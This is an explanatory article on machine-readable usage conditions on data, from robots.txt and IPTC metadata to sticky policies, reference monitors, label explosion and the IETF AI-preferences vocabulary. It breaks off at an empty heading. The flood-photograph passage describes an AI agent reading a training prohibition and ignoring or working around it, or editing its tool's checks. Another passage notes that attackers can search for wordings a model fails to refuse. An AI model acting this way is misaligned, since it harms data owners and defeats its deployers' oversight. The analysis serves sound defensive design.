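# Attaching usage conditions to data as a check on AI systems

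## Conditions that travel with data: the basic ideas

A usage condition is a statement, attached to data, about what a recipient may do with it. A patient might let a hospital share a medical record with researchers, provided they delete it after three years. A photographer might let a newspaper publish a picture but forbid anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model on it. Some conditions are a single line of text that a program can read and then ignore. Others come with encryption, or with software that can block a forbidden use.

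### Access and usage

Access control, a long-standing concern of computer security, determines who may obtain which data and under which circumstances. Usage control is the research field that also covers what recipients may do with the data afterwards. Etalle, Pretschner and colleagues, summarising a research seminar on the subject, give "delete after thirty days" and "use only for scientific purposes" as typical rules. A password cannot enforce such rules, because they apply to what people do once they already have the data. Akaichi and Kirrane (2022) write in their survey of the field, *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness*, that traditional access control gives owners no say over how their data is used once the recipient has access.

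Whoever receives data can also pass it on. *Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) describes a mobile phone that sends its location to the phone network, which sends it on to a company offering a location-based service. The phone's owner never deals with that company, so if the owner wants it to delete the location afterwards, the network has to pass on the demand together with the data.

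AI makes the problem more acute because so much of the data involved is public. Anyone may fetch an open web page, so its owner has already allowed access. The remaining question is how the page may be used, and a single download can now serve very different uses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, is working on a common vocabulary for these uses. The September 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), distinguishes between training a generative model on a file, giving the file to such a model as input, and using it in a search engine that sends people to the original. The working group has not agreed on these categories yet, but they illustrate why blocking access is a poor tool here. A newspaper that wants visitors from search engines but doesn't want its articles used for training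 has to let the search engine's software in, and then cannot see what happens to the copies.

### A file beside the data: robots.txt

The robot exclusion standard, the best-known machine-readable condition on the web, began as a way to keep badly behaved programs off other people's servers. According to the Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), some robots in 1993 and 1994 had swamped servers with rapid requests, and some had accessed scripts with side effects, such as casting votes. Martijn Koster, who ran a website himself, proposed a plain text file that would tell robots where not to go. A mailing list of robot authors and other interested people reached a consensus on 30 June 1994. Three days later, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation already used the file or had promised to soon. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* states that the standard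 is "not enforced by anybody".

Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) points out that after 25 years the protocol had still not become an official internet standard, and that developers had come to interpret it somewhat differently. The IETF published a standard in September 2022, RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues.

The file sits at the root of a website under the name robots.txt. It addresses crawlers, programs that collect many pages for a search index or a training set. A newspaper's file might read:

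```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /photos/
Allow: /photos/press/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

Each group starts with one or more user-agent lines, which name the crawlers it applies to, and then lists paths those crawlers may or may not fetch. In the example, ExampleBot is barred from the whole site. The group marked with an asterisk applies to any other crawler, which must skip the photos but may still fetch the press pictures, because the longest matching path takes precedence. The 1994 version had only Disallow rules. Where an Allow and a Disallow rule match equally well, the crawler should follow the Allow, and it may fetch any path that no rule matches. If the server replies that it has no robots.txt file, the crawler may fetch anything, but if the server is failing, the crawler must assume that everything is off limits.

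The crawler's operator picks the crawler's name, downloads the file, does the matching and decides what to do with the result, while the server only supplies the file. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization", and they recommend proper authentication for owners who want to control access. They add that listing a path in the file makes it easier to find, because the file is public.

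When someone copies a picture from the site, robots.txt stays behind on the server. Nothing in the copy points back to it.

### Four other places for a condition

A server can also send a condition along with the content. Programs fetch web pages over a protocol called HTTP, in which every response opens with a few header lines about the content that follows. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes a header line in which the server can refuse AI training, and a matching line for robots.txt. Allow and Disallow would then govern what programs may fetch, and the new line would govern how they may use it. The header applies to the content of that one response. Ordinary downloading saves the content without the header, so the saved copy carries no condition.

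Photographers can put usage conditions inside the image file. In October 2023, the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news media, approved a metadata field called "Data Mining", with values such as "Prohibited for AI/ML training". The field stays with the image when someone moves or syndicates it, unless a tool strips the metadata (IPTC, 2023). Illyes and Thomson expect embedding to work well for this reason, but they note that each file type needs its own method and that plain text has no standard place for metadata.

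Encryption ties the condition to the data more tightly. A sticky policy is a machine-readable policy that goes wherever the data goes, an idea that dates from the early 2000s. Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner (2002), in the IBM research report *Privacy-enabled Services for Enterprises*, proposed associating a policy with every piece of personal data a company collected, to help large companies that had lost track of which customer had consented to what. This version relied on the company's own systems to keep policy and data together. Researchers at HP Labs added encryption in 2003. Two of them, Pearson and Casassa Mont (2011), explain in *Sticky Policies* that the data travels encrypted and an outside authority releases the key once it is satisfied about the recipient. A copy of the encrypted file keeps its policy and is useless without the key. But "the binding is broken", as Pearson and Casassa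 Mont put it, when the recipient copies the data after decrypting it, because that copy is an ordinary file.

Unlike all of these, a label need not come from the sender. The system that handles the data assigns it, as when a company's document store tags a contract as confidential and readable only by the legal department. Keeping a label on every copy is hard because the same data can exist in several forms at once. The *Overview* of usage control research at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) gives the example of one downloaded picture, which exists at the same time as network packets, an object in the browser's model of the page, a grid of pixels and a file in the cache. A label on the cached file does not cover the pixels unless some software follows the data from one form to the next, which is called information-flow control. A copy therefore keeps its label where the system tracks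 the copying, but loses it on leaving the system unless the receiving system also understands the label.

### One photograph, from crawler to agent

Suppose a freelance photographer sells a newspaper a picture of a flooded street and sets the metadata field to prohibit AI training. The newspaper puts the picture on its public website. Its robots.txt lets crawlers in so that search engines can find the page, but the newspaper states "no AI training" in both robots.txt and the header.

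A crawler arrives and reads robots.txt, if its operator built it to. The operator could stop it here, and so could the newspaper, whose server can refuse the request, but the photographer could not. Image creators often cannot edit robots.txt on the sites that show their work. In a position paper for the IETF, the IPTC gave this as one reason for putting the condition in the image itself. In this case the newspaper accepts the visit but objects to something that may happen months later on somebody else's computers.

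Next, someone building a dataset takes the picture and its caption, shrinks the picture and stores both among millions of others. The robots.txt rules and the header are already gone unless the crawler's operator kept a record of them. The embedded field survives if the resizing software preserves it. At this stage, only the dataset's builder can read the field or leave the picture out. If the newspaper later tightened robots.txt, the change would not affect the existing copy, because under the IETF draft a crawler applies the rules in force when it fetched the picture.

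Then a developer trains an image generator on the dataset. The training software processes pixels and captions, and it will detect the condition only if the dataset's builder kept it and the developer wrote a filter to look for it. Only the developer can stop the use. Training turns the picture into small adjustments to the model's parameters, so afterwards there is no file to carry the field. Keller and Thomson include a passage saying that honouring preferences would mean passing them on with the finished model, but the working group has not decided whether to keep it.

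Later, a user asks a chatbot about the flood. The chatbot sends out a page fetcher, a program that retrieves a page on demand to answer one person's question, and the newspaper's page, including the picture, goes into the model as input. The newspaper's condition doesn't cover this, because it forbids only training and the draft vocabulary puts this kind of retrieval in a separate category, "AI Use". (If the user had pasted in the link, even that category might not apply; the draft leaves the point open.) It is also unclear whether a page fetcher has to consult robots.txt. The 1994 document defines robots as programs that traverse many pages by following links, and a program that opens one page for one reader resembles a browser. RFC 9309 uses the broader term "automated clients". Either way, the fetcher's operator decides whether to check the file. The newspaper does regain some control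 at this step, because its server is again part of the exchange and can refuse the fetcher's request.

The last system to handle the photograph is an AI agent, a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. An employee of a marketing firm asks one to collect flood pictures and train a small image generator on them. The agent searches, downloads the photograph and inspects the file, and the words "Prohibited for AI/ML training" may appear in the text it is working from. This is the first point in the photograph's journey where the model itself can read the condition. It may leave the picture out, read the field but use the picture anyway, or never open the metadata. The newspaper's server could still have blocked the download, and the marketing firm could block the training run, for example by having the tool that starts it reject any image with that field.

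This last safeguard matters because a firm cannot write out an agent's steps in advance. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, call this a central difficulty, because agents choose their own execution paths while permissions and circumstances may change as the agents work. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends enforcing consequential prohibitions, where feasible, in ways that do not depend on how the agent interprets them.

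### When the recipient is unwilling

The test of any such condition is whether it holds when the recipient does not want to honour it.

Robots.txt, the header and the metadata field do not pass, and were not designed to. They are preference signals, which are machine-readable conditions that a recipient can follow or ignore. Keller and Thomson say outright that the recipient has a choice and that preferences "are not a security mechanism". The signals are still useful, because in some jurisdictions stating a preference creates a legal obligation, and a company that means to respect an owner's wishes needs some way to learn them.

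But many of these mechanisms were developed among people who were willing to follow them. The author of a web robot in 1994 had little to gain from crawling an endless tree of temporary pages, and Karjoth and colleagues addressed their system to companies "willing to implement fair privacy practices". An AI developer, by contrast, may want exactly the pictures that the photographer is withholding.

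A condition passes the test only if it has an enforcement point, a component that can permit or stop a use, and the person who wants the use doesn't control that component. An encrypted file has such a point until the recipient unlocks it. A label has one if the recipient doesn't control the software that checks it.

Who counts as the recipient changes along the photograph's route. During crawling and training, it is the developer, whose goals determine whether the photographer's condition is respected. The model doesn't control how the training data is gathered and may not exist yet, so its later good behaviour cannot keep the picture out of the dataset. Once an agent is at work, the model's behaviour matters too, because the marketing firm may sincerely want to respect the condition and still find that its agent has overlooked it or worked around it. A check in the firm's training tool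 would constrain the agent but not the firm, which can switch it off. To be protected against the firm, the photographer would need a lock whose key someone else keeps, but a news picture meant for every reader has to be delivered unlocked.

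## Usage-control theory: which conditions can be enforced, and by whom

Someone who holds the key to a locked file can enforce some conditions on its use but not others. They can easily enforce "do not open before Monday". "Use only for research" is much harder to enforce, because the keyholder would have to know what the recipient does with the file after opening it. Researchers have studied this difference since the early 2000s, and most of their results depend on which events an enforcement point can detect and which of those it can stop.

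### Checks before and during use

Traditional access control checks a request once, and the permission then lasts until someone withdraws it. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu proposed a richer model, UCON, that bases the decision on three kinds of test. Authorisations test attributes of the user and the data, such as a role, a security clearance or a credit balance. Obligations are actions the user must take, such as filling in a form before reading a company's white paper or keeping an advertisement open while logged in. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day, the location or whether the system is under attack.

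A system can run each test before use begins and repeat it during use. A hospital might check a researcher's accreditation when she opens a patient's record, check again every few minutes, and close the record if the accreditation lapses. Park and Sandhu remark that few systems at the time did this.

Attributes can also change through use. If a listener pays a music library a dollar per hour, the system can add up the time after each track. If the listener has prepaid, the system has to deduct credit while the music plays, or the listener could overrun the balance. The condition "print twice" needs a counter that drops with every printout. Park and Sandhu combine the three kinds of test with two times of checking (before or during use) and four options for updating attributes (never, before, during or after). That gives 24 cases, of which they keep 16 as useful. For example, they drop cases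 where the system checks only before use but updates an attribute during it, because the new value could not affect anything until the next request.

Changing attributes make a usage-control system harder to get right. *Specifying a Usage Control System*, which deals with a later extension of UCON, identifies continuous control, obligations and concurrency as the parts that are difficult even to specify. For example, if a researcher with one download left sends two requests at once, and the system reads the counter for both before lowering it, both requests go through.

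The model also includes a party left out of the access question, the "identifiee", who is the person the data describes. When a hospital provides a patient's record to a researcher, the patient is the identifiee, the hospital is the provider, and the researcher is the consumer. All three might want a say in how the record is used, but Park and Sandhu's core models cover only the decision about the researcher.

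They also leave out obligations that affect only later requests, such as filing a monthly report to keep a library subscription. "Delete after 30 days" is left out too, because the deletion falls due a month after the system grants the request. A duty that falls due after the decision therefore needs some other means of enforcement. Akaichi and Kirrane count duties after use as part of usage control, so the field aims to cover them even though this model does not.

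### Prevention and detection

Preventive enforcement stops a forbidden use, while detective enforcement uncovers it or at least collects evidence of it. In Akaichi and Kirrane's survey, a preventive mechanism can refuse a request, delay it until the user has met an obligation, or revoke access. A detective mechanism relies on logs, audits and notifications. Their example of a clause that calls for detection is a requirement to delete data. A provider can hardly tell whether the data is gone, but may be able to get evidence that the recipient's system ran the delete command. If the evidence points to a breach, the provider can lower the recipient's trust rating or take legal action.

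Some evidence of how much of a typical contract is preventive and how much is detective comes from data spaces, where organisations exchange data directly under machine-readable contracts. In the Mobility Data Space, founded in 2021, companies and public bodies trade data such as vehicle positions and passenger counts. Members use a program called a connector, which negotiates the contract and transfers the data. *Policy Patterns for Usage Control in Data Spaces* (Dam, Krimbacher and Neumaier, 2023) collects 22 kinds of clause that such contracts might contain and classifies each as preventive or detective.

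Eleven of the clauses are preventive and 11 are detective. The preventive clauses include limits on the number of requests, the volume of data, the bandwidth and the period of access, all of which the provider can apply at its own connector. The eight clauses about what the recipient does with data it has already received are all detective. They cover where the recipient stores the data, whether it encrypts, aggregates or anonymises it, whether it logs its processing, for what purpose it uses the data, on what terms it passes the data on, and when it deletes it.

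One sample policy from Dam and colleagues contains both kinds of condition. It is written in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a widely adopted language for permissions and duties. The recipient may read at most 1,024 mebibytes of a file, must anonymise it and must delete it before 10 July 2023. The provider's connector can count what it sends and stop at the limit. The other two conditions are equally precise and machine-readable, but they concern what happens inside the recipient's company.

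### A key held by someone else

The encrypted sticky policies from HP Labs depend on an outside body to release the key, which Pearson and Casassa Mont call a trusted authority. Each party has a public key, with which others can encrypt messages to it and check its signatures, and a matching private key that it keeps to itself. If a patient sends a medical record to a research institute, the exchange runs as follows:

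1. The patient's software writes the policy, generates a random key K and encrypts the record with K.
2. It computes a hash of the policy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It encrypts K and the fingerprint together so that only the authority can open them, signs the result, and sends it to the institute with the policy and the encrypted record.
3. The institute passes the policy and the locked key on to the authority. The record itself stays behind.
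4. The authority checks the policy and the institute. It may accept a signed promise, consult a blacklist or a reputation system, or require the institute's computers to prove what software they run. It logs what the institute has promised.
5. If everything is in order, the authority encrypts K and the fingerprint again, this time for the institute, which checks the fingerprint and decrypts the record.

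The fingerprint stops the institute from swapping in a laxer policy, because the new text would not match it. The patient's software can also encrypt different parts of the record under different keys, so the authority can release a diagnosis and withhold the name.

In a variant called identifier-based encryption, any text can serve as the encryption key, including the policy itself, and the authority computes the matching decryption key only when somebody qualifies for it. *The HP Time Vault Service* (2003) applied this to confidential information with a release date, using encryption keys that specify the time of disclosure. A company could distribute its results in advance this way, and readers couldn't open them until the authority released the key. "Delete after 30 days" is far harder to enforce because it ends access at a set time instead of starting it. By then the recipient has had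 the decrypted record for a month, so the authority can't prevent access by withholding a key.

After the fifth step, the policy depends on the recipient keeping a logged promise. Pearson and Casassa Mont list recipients who break their promises to the authority as an open problem, and they found that existing ways of protecting data after decryption scaled poorly or required too much of the recipient's hardware and operating system. The log helps a patient who already suspects a breach, since it shows who asked for the key and on what terms. But Pasquier, Singh and colleagues point out in *CamFlow* (2015) that an authority can blacklist a cheating service only after somebody has detected the breach, and the log does not show what the service did with the record.

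A sender who doubts the recipient can also send less. EnCoRe, a British research project on consent that included Pearson and Casassa Mont, planned for recipients without compatible software. Its system would rate how trustworthy they were and, if necessary, leave out details or supply only statistics.

### Several authorities instead of one

If the trusted authority goes offline, nobody can open anything new, and if an attacker takes it over, its checks are worthless. Pearson and Casassa Mont suggested splitting the key into shares held by several authorities, so that rebuilding it would require, say, any three of five.

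*Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues, 2026) describes SPEAR-Q, a system that divides the decision, rather than the key, among several servers and requires a quorum, a minimum number that must agree. Each server holds the current policy and its own records of consent, context and the user's risk score, evaluates the request independently, and signs its verdict. A verifier discards verdicts that are stale, malformed or wrongly signed, and approves the request only if more than half of all the servers approve. With N servers, at least ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 must approve, for example four out of seven. Missing verdicts do not lower this threshold, so the system refuses the request when too few servers respond.

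Nazir and colleagues ran SPEAR-Q on separate machines in an Airbus facility for simulating cyberattacks, with requests based on hospital records. A typical policy would let a doctor read an MRI record inside the hospital between 8:00 and 18:00, given valid consent and a risk score of at most 0.60. The researchers then made up to three of the seven servers sign false approvals while the honest ones refused. SPEAR-Q released nothing in these trials, or in others where three or fewer servers were reachable. Because release requires four approvals, correct code could not have produced any other result, so the trials only test whether the code applies that rule correctly. The design offers no protection if four of the seven servers are dishonest, and Nazir and colleagues do not claim that it does.

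The system was fast enough for a hospital ward, though larger groups of servers slowed it down. A single request took about 20 milliseconds with three servers and 30 with seven. With 100 requests at once, the averages rose to 0.8 and 1.7 seconds. All 9,000 requests in the speed tests completed. Nazir and colleagues did not test a version with one central authority, so it is unclear how much of the delay comes from splitting the decision. They also assume that the verifier, the organisation holding the data and the issuer of the policy are honest, so the owner still has to trust all three.

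The risk score is a changing attribute of the kind that Park and Sandhu described, and it shows how such attributes can go wrong. On each server, the score falls by 0.05 after an approval and rises by 0.10 after a refusal. A user whose score climbs above 0.60 is refused, which raises the score further, and under the published rule only an approval can lower it. The user therefore stays locked out unless someone resets the score. Nazir and colleagues describe the values as prototype settings, not a calibrated model of risk, but anyone deploying such a system would have to find lockouts like this before users encountered them.

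SPEAR-Q decides each request separately, including requests to share the data further, but this works only as long as the people involved keep sending requests. Nazir and colleagues themselves cite a case in which someone stopped doing so. In 2025, the US health department reported on an investigation of BayCare Health System, a Florida healthcare provider. Someone had opened a patient's electronic record using the credentials of a medical practice that was entitled to access. A person later contacted the patient with photographs of her printed records and a video of the electronic one.

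### Enforcement on the recipient's machine

To control what happens after decryption, the data owner needs an enforcement point inside the recipient's computer. Trusted hardware is the usual proposal. A chip takes a fingerprint of each piece of software the computer loads, then signs the list of fingerprints with a key that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to extract. The authority releases the decryption key only if the list matches software it trusts. The approved software can then display or analyse the data but prevent the recipient from saving an unprotected copy. Pearson and Casassa Mont's protocol includes this check as an option, and the authority could use it in the fourth step instead of relying on a promise.

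The owner now has to trust the chip's maker and the approved software instead of the recipient's good intentions. An attacker who has the machine can spend as long as necessary trying to defeat the chip or the software. Park and Sandhu, writing when Microsoft and an Intel-led alliance were promoting early versions of this technology, called the trustworthiness of a monitor on the user's machine a "relative issue" that depends on the business. A film studio may accept a few leaks, but a hospital cannot. No chip in the computer can stop a person from filming the screen, as happened with the BayCare patient's record.

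In computer security, the part of a system that decides whether to allow each attempted access is called a reference monitor. It must meet three requirements. Every use must pass through it, which is called complete mediation. The people and programs it constrains must be unable to alter it or switch it off. It must also be small enough to check thoroughly.

The marketing firm from the flood-picture example might make its training tool reject images marked "Prohibited for AI/ML training". If the firm's AI agent can write and run its own training script instead, the check doesn't provide complete mediation. If the agent can edit the tool's settings, the check isn't tamper-proof either. The firm can fix both problems by taking those powers away from the agent, because it controls the computers.

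Pasquier and colleagues argue that sticky policies fall short on the requirement of smallness because the data owner must trust a relatively large amount of software. CamFlow, their system for cloud computing, puts the check in the operating system. Whenever a program asks the operating system to read a file or send a message, CamFlow compares the labels of the two sides and allows or blocks the transfer. The programs can run unmodified, and nobody needs to trust them. CamFlow can also log the attempts it blocks. The data owner still has to trust the cloud provider, which runs the operating system and could replace it.

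Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a language model would be a poor foundation for the monitor, even though it can read conditions written in ordinary English. A model that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If the errors were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and a more than 99% chance in 500. Real attackers can do better than chance by searching for wordings that the model fails to refuse. A large model also fails the requirement that someone be able to check the monitor, because nobody can inspect the model and prove that it will always apply a rule. Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defences built on a model may be impossible, and they recommend fixed checks outside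 it. Developers of label-tracking agents have taken this approach.

### What even a perfect monitor cannot do

Even a monitor that meets all three requirements can't enforce some policies, however good the software is. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, showed this in 2000 in *Enforceable Security Policies*. He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later or would have done in a different run.

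So the monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be remedied later. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. An example is "Send no messages after reading the secret file." The monitor records whether the program has read the file and, if it has, halts the program when it first tries to send a message. "Delete the file eventually" is not a safety property. The program might still delete the file no matter how long it has waited, so the monitor can never establish that the policy has been violated.

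Another class of policies cannot be enforced exactly because a single run cannot reveal a violation. For example, "the secret must not influence the output" means that the output would have been the same if the secret had been different. A monitor that watches one run can't check this. It can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the same result, such as blocking every output after the program has accessed the secret, but this also stops many harmless outputs. Systems that track labels make the same tradeoff by treating any contact with labelled data as influence, since they can't measure the influence itself.

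David Basin and colleagues returned to the problem in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013), which separates events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. "After a failed login, wait three seconds before the next attempt" is enforceable, because the monitor can block an early attempt. "Answer every request within three seconds" is also a safety property, since any violation happens at a definite moment. But it is not enforceable, because the violation happens when the three seconds run out, and the monitor cannot stop time from passing. A policy is therefore enforceable in this sense only if the monitor can always avoid a violation by blocking something within its control.

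### "Research only; delete after 30 days; do not train"

These results apply to a policy such as "research only; delete after 30 days; do not train", which a hospital might attach to patient records.

A monitor can't observe whether data is used for "research only", because that condition describes a purpose rather than an event. The same calculation on the same records can end up in a medical journal or in an insurer's price list. A monitor can observe which account opened which file with which program, and where the results went. The hospital therefore has to replace the purpose with conditions the monitor can check, such as a list of accredited researchers, a set of approved programs and a list of permitted destinations for results. Pasquier and colleagues give a comparable example, in which medical data must pass through consent checking and anonymisation before it can go to research.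 To enforce such conditions, a monitor has to observe every access and control everywhere the results are sent. It still can't stop an accredited researcher from reading the results and telling an insurer about them.

"Delete after 30 days" is violated at a definite moment, but the violation is caused by the passage of time. Halting the researcher's program on day 30 doesn't prevent it, because the file would remain on the disk. The monitor must be able to delete the file itself, which requires locating every copy, including backups. A better method is to turn the duty into a prohibition, "Do not open after day 30", which whoever controls the decryption keys can enforce. If the records exist only in encrypted form and the software has to fetch a new key every day, the hospital can stop issuing keys on day 30. This works even if the researcher disconnects the computer or turns back its clock,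 provided that the software discards each key after use. Both methods fail if even one unencrypted copy has left the controlled system.

"Do not train" is a safety property if it means that no training program may read the records. To enforce it, the monitor has to recognise the label on the records, identify which programs do training and block them from reading the records. Identifying these programs is the hardest step, because training consists of ordinary arithmetic on data, and a recipient could register a training script as statistical analysis. A list of approved programs is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones. The label also has to carry over to anything made from the records, or the recipient could write summaries of them and train a model on those.

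If "do not train" means that the records must not influence any model, it is the same kind of claim as the one about the secret and the output. Testing it directly would require comparing the model with another that had never had contact with the records. A monitor can only keep the records, and everything derived from them, out of training.

Inside a sealed research environment that the hospital runs, the hospital can enforce a workable substitute for each of the three clauses. If it releases the records to a university under a sticky policy worded the same way, it can verify who receives them, but after that it depends on the university's own monitor or on trusted hardware. If somebody puts the records on a public website with the same three clauses in the metadata, there is no monitor outside the recipient's control, and violations can at best be detected.

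### What happens when data is combined

The discussion so far has assumed one dataset with one policy, but AI developers combine data from many sources. Information-flow control requires combined data to carry the restrictions of every source. In CamFlow, each file or process has a secrecy label, which is a set of tags such as "medical" or "bob". Data may flow from A to B only if B's label includes every tag in A's label, written S(A) ⊆ S(B). If a file C draws on both A and B, the smallest label it can have is therefore the union of theirs, S(C) = S(A) ∪ S(B). A report that uses Bob's and Alice's medical data carries the tags "medical", "bob" and "alice", and may go only to recipients cleared for all three.

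CamFlow also has integrity labels, which certify data instead of restricting it. These follow the opposite rule, so a combined file keeps only the tags that all its source files share. If a developer tagged files as "cleared for training", a dataset would keep that tag only if every file in it had the tag.

Under the union rule, a restriction that is rare among single documents becomes common among sets of documents. Suppose that 1% of all documents carry a "do not train" tag. The probability that a random set contains no tagged document falls just below 50% at 69 documents. It is about 37% for 100 documents (0.99^100) and about 0.004% for 1,000 (0.99^1,000). A set of a million documents would have an even chance of containing no tagged document only if about one document in 1.4 million carried the tag.

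This calculation treats documents as independent, but one website usually applies the same condition to all its pages. If 1,000 pages came from ten sites, and 1% of sites had the restriction, the set would be free of it about 90% of the time (0.99^10). At the same rate, a training set that draws on thousands of sites would still almost certainly include restricted pages.

Labels also grow when there are several kinds of restriction. If the restricted 1% is split evenly among 20 different tags, a set of 1,000 documents will carry about eight of the tags on average, and a set of 10,000 will carry nearly all 20. If every owner has a personal tag, as Bob does in CamFlow, the number of tags has no fixed limit. Ten million documents, 1% of them restricted and each by a different owner, produce a label with 100,000 tags. This growth is known as label explosion, or label creep. Once nearly everything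 in a system carries nearly every tag, the labels no longer distinguish permitted flows from forbidden ones. The operator can then either let the system block almost everything or remove tags.

CamFlow lets a process with the right privilege remove a tag, for instance after anonymising medical data for research. This works for a hospital, which knows its patients' records and can decide when they are anonymous enough. A developer whose dataset carries tags from 100,000 owners has no authority to make that decision unless the owners grant it.

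A more flexible rule than the union would help. *On Durable Data Usage Policies across AI Model Supply Chain* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every dataset or model should carry a policy derived from the policies of its inputs and the processing step that produced it. Under such a rule, a duty to delete raw records might lapse once they have been reduced to a national average, while a ban on commercial use might persist. This is a position paper without experiments, and somebody would still have to decide how training affects each kind of clause.

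Policies can also contradict each other when combined. *Automated Policy Negotiation* (Hochstenbach, Esteves and Verborgh, 2025) discusses pairs in which one policy permits what the other forbids. Some pairs clash only at certain times, as when one policy lets Alice use a file at weekends and the other forbids it on the first day of the month. ODRL lets policy writers specify whether permissions or prohibitions take precedence. If one policy favours permissions and the other prohibitions, the combined policy is void under the ODRL standard. The union rule avoids this by keeping every restriction, which can leave a dataset that nobody may use.

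Under the union rule, a trained model inherits the restrictions on every document in its training data, including documents that made no difference to it, because training uses them all to update the same parameters. A label with fewer restrictions would be justified only by a way to trace which documents influenced the model or to remove their influence afterwards. Experiments on trained models must determine whether either can be done reliably.

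Alternatively, the developer can remove restricted documents before training, while they are still separate files with separate labels. In the example, the developer loses only 1% of the data this way. But the filter would have to be extremely good to satisfy the union rule. If it caught 99% of the restricted documents in a collection of a million, 100 would remain and the model would still carry the tag, even though the owners of the other 9,900 would have got what they asked for.

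## What the do-not-train specifications say

A filter can exclude a document only if its owner has refused training in a form the filter recognises. On the web, owners have mostly refused by naming each AI company's crawler in robots.txt, and the list of names keeps growing. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, which monitors publishers' sites, tracks 63 of these names.

Two newer efforts would let an owner make one statement about use instead. The IETF's AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) has spent nearly two years on a shared vocabulary. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that this work began partly because of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to respect machine-readable preferences. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced plans to support a simpler signal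 that an Anthropic engineer had written.

### Yes, no and unknown

In the AIPREF vocabulary, an owner pairs a category of use with the letter y or n. By writing `train-ai=n, search=y`, an owner refuses AI training and permits use in search engines. The August 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson had only these two categories. The September draft adds a category called `ai-use`.

Whoever reads the line classifies each category as allowed, disallowed or unknown. A category the owner did not mention is unknown, and if there is no line, every category is unknown. Keller and Thomson note that a recipient might replace "unknown" with a default, but they take no position on which default. A developer can therefore follow the draft whether it treats "unknown" as permission or refusal.

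Owners can also contradict themselves. Suppose that the newspaper with the flood picture has this robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=y
```

Its server, which another department runs, sends the picture with this header:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

The Allow rule lets the crawler fetch the picture. The crawler's operator has one statement allowing training and one disallowing it. Under the draft's rule for combining statements, one "disallowed" overrides any number of "allowed" statements, so training is disallowed. Neither statement mentions search, so the preference for search stays unknown. If the newspaper has sold the developer a training licence, Keller and Thomson expect the licence to apply despite the header, unless its terms say otherwise.

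Mistakes have the opposite effect. Keller and Thomson give this line as an example:

```
train-ai=y, train-ai, search=n, search="n"
```

Each category appears twice, and only the last entry for each counts. The second `train-ai` has no value, which the underlying syntax treats as "true" rather than the letter y. The second `search` has its n in quotation marks, which makes it a piece of text rather than the bare letter the format requires. Both preferences are therefore treated as unknown, although a person would probably guess that the owner wanted to allow training and refuse search.

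A capital letter is a more likely mistake. If the newspaper writes `Train-AI=n, search=y`, the whole line fails to parse, and the preferences about both training and search are lost. The newspaper gets no error message, because the software that reads the line belongs to someone else.

In the AIPREF vocabulary, an error removes the refusal and leaves the recipient to choose, which is reasonable for a message between parties who want to understand each other. Systems meant to keep people out handle errors the opposite way. In the hospital system that split its decisions among several servers, a malformed verdict did not count as an approval, so an error could only make the system stricter.

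### What counts as training

The group has had more trouble with the categories than with the syntax. A forerunner, the IETF's *Short Usage Strings for AI* (February 2025), proposed strings as simple as `ai=n,search=y`. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, July 2025) defined AI training as processing data to identify statistical trends in order to produce an AI system, which would have covered a spam filter. A last call later that year, the round of comments meant to settle a draft, ended without agreement, and in 2026 the editors removed the terms that had caused the most trouble.

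The version that remained in August was much narrower, and defined training as using a file to change the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. The September draft also covers models made available for generating content, and expressly excludes models used only for classification, ranking or scoring. Cooper reports that the group has made progress on training and has provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. The group is still arguing over the broader category, which has had names such as "AI use", "inference" and "grounding".

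The September definition depends on how people use a model, regardless of what it can do. If a company trained a large language model on the newspaper's articles but used it only to sort support tickets, `train-ai=n` would not apply. If the company later offered it as a chatbot, the model would then count as generative, but the articles would already have shaped its parameters.

The search category contains another exception. Permission for search covers any processing inside the search application, including training AI models, as long as the results are used only to select pages and direct people to them. This category takes precedence over the others, so a newspaper that writes `train-ai=n, search=y` still allows a search company to train a ranking model on its articles, but not to use that model to write summaries of them.

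Anyone can check whether a search result links to the original page, so search fits Keller and Thomson's claim that the categories describe "concrete, observable outcomes". But a newspaper cannot observe a change to a model's parameters, or find out whether a search company keeps its ranking model separate from its chatbot. These conditions concern purpose, like the hospital's "research only", and only someone inside the company can check them.

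### The draft that attaches preferences to pages

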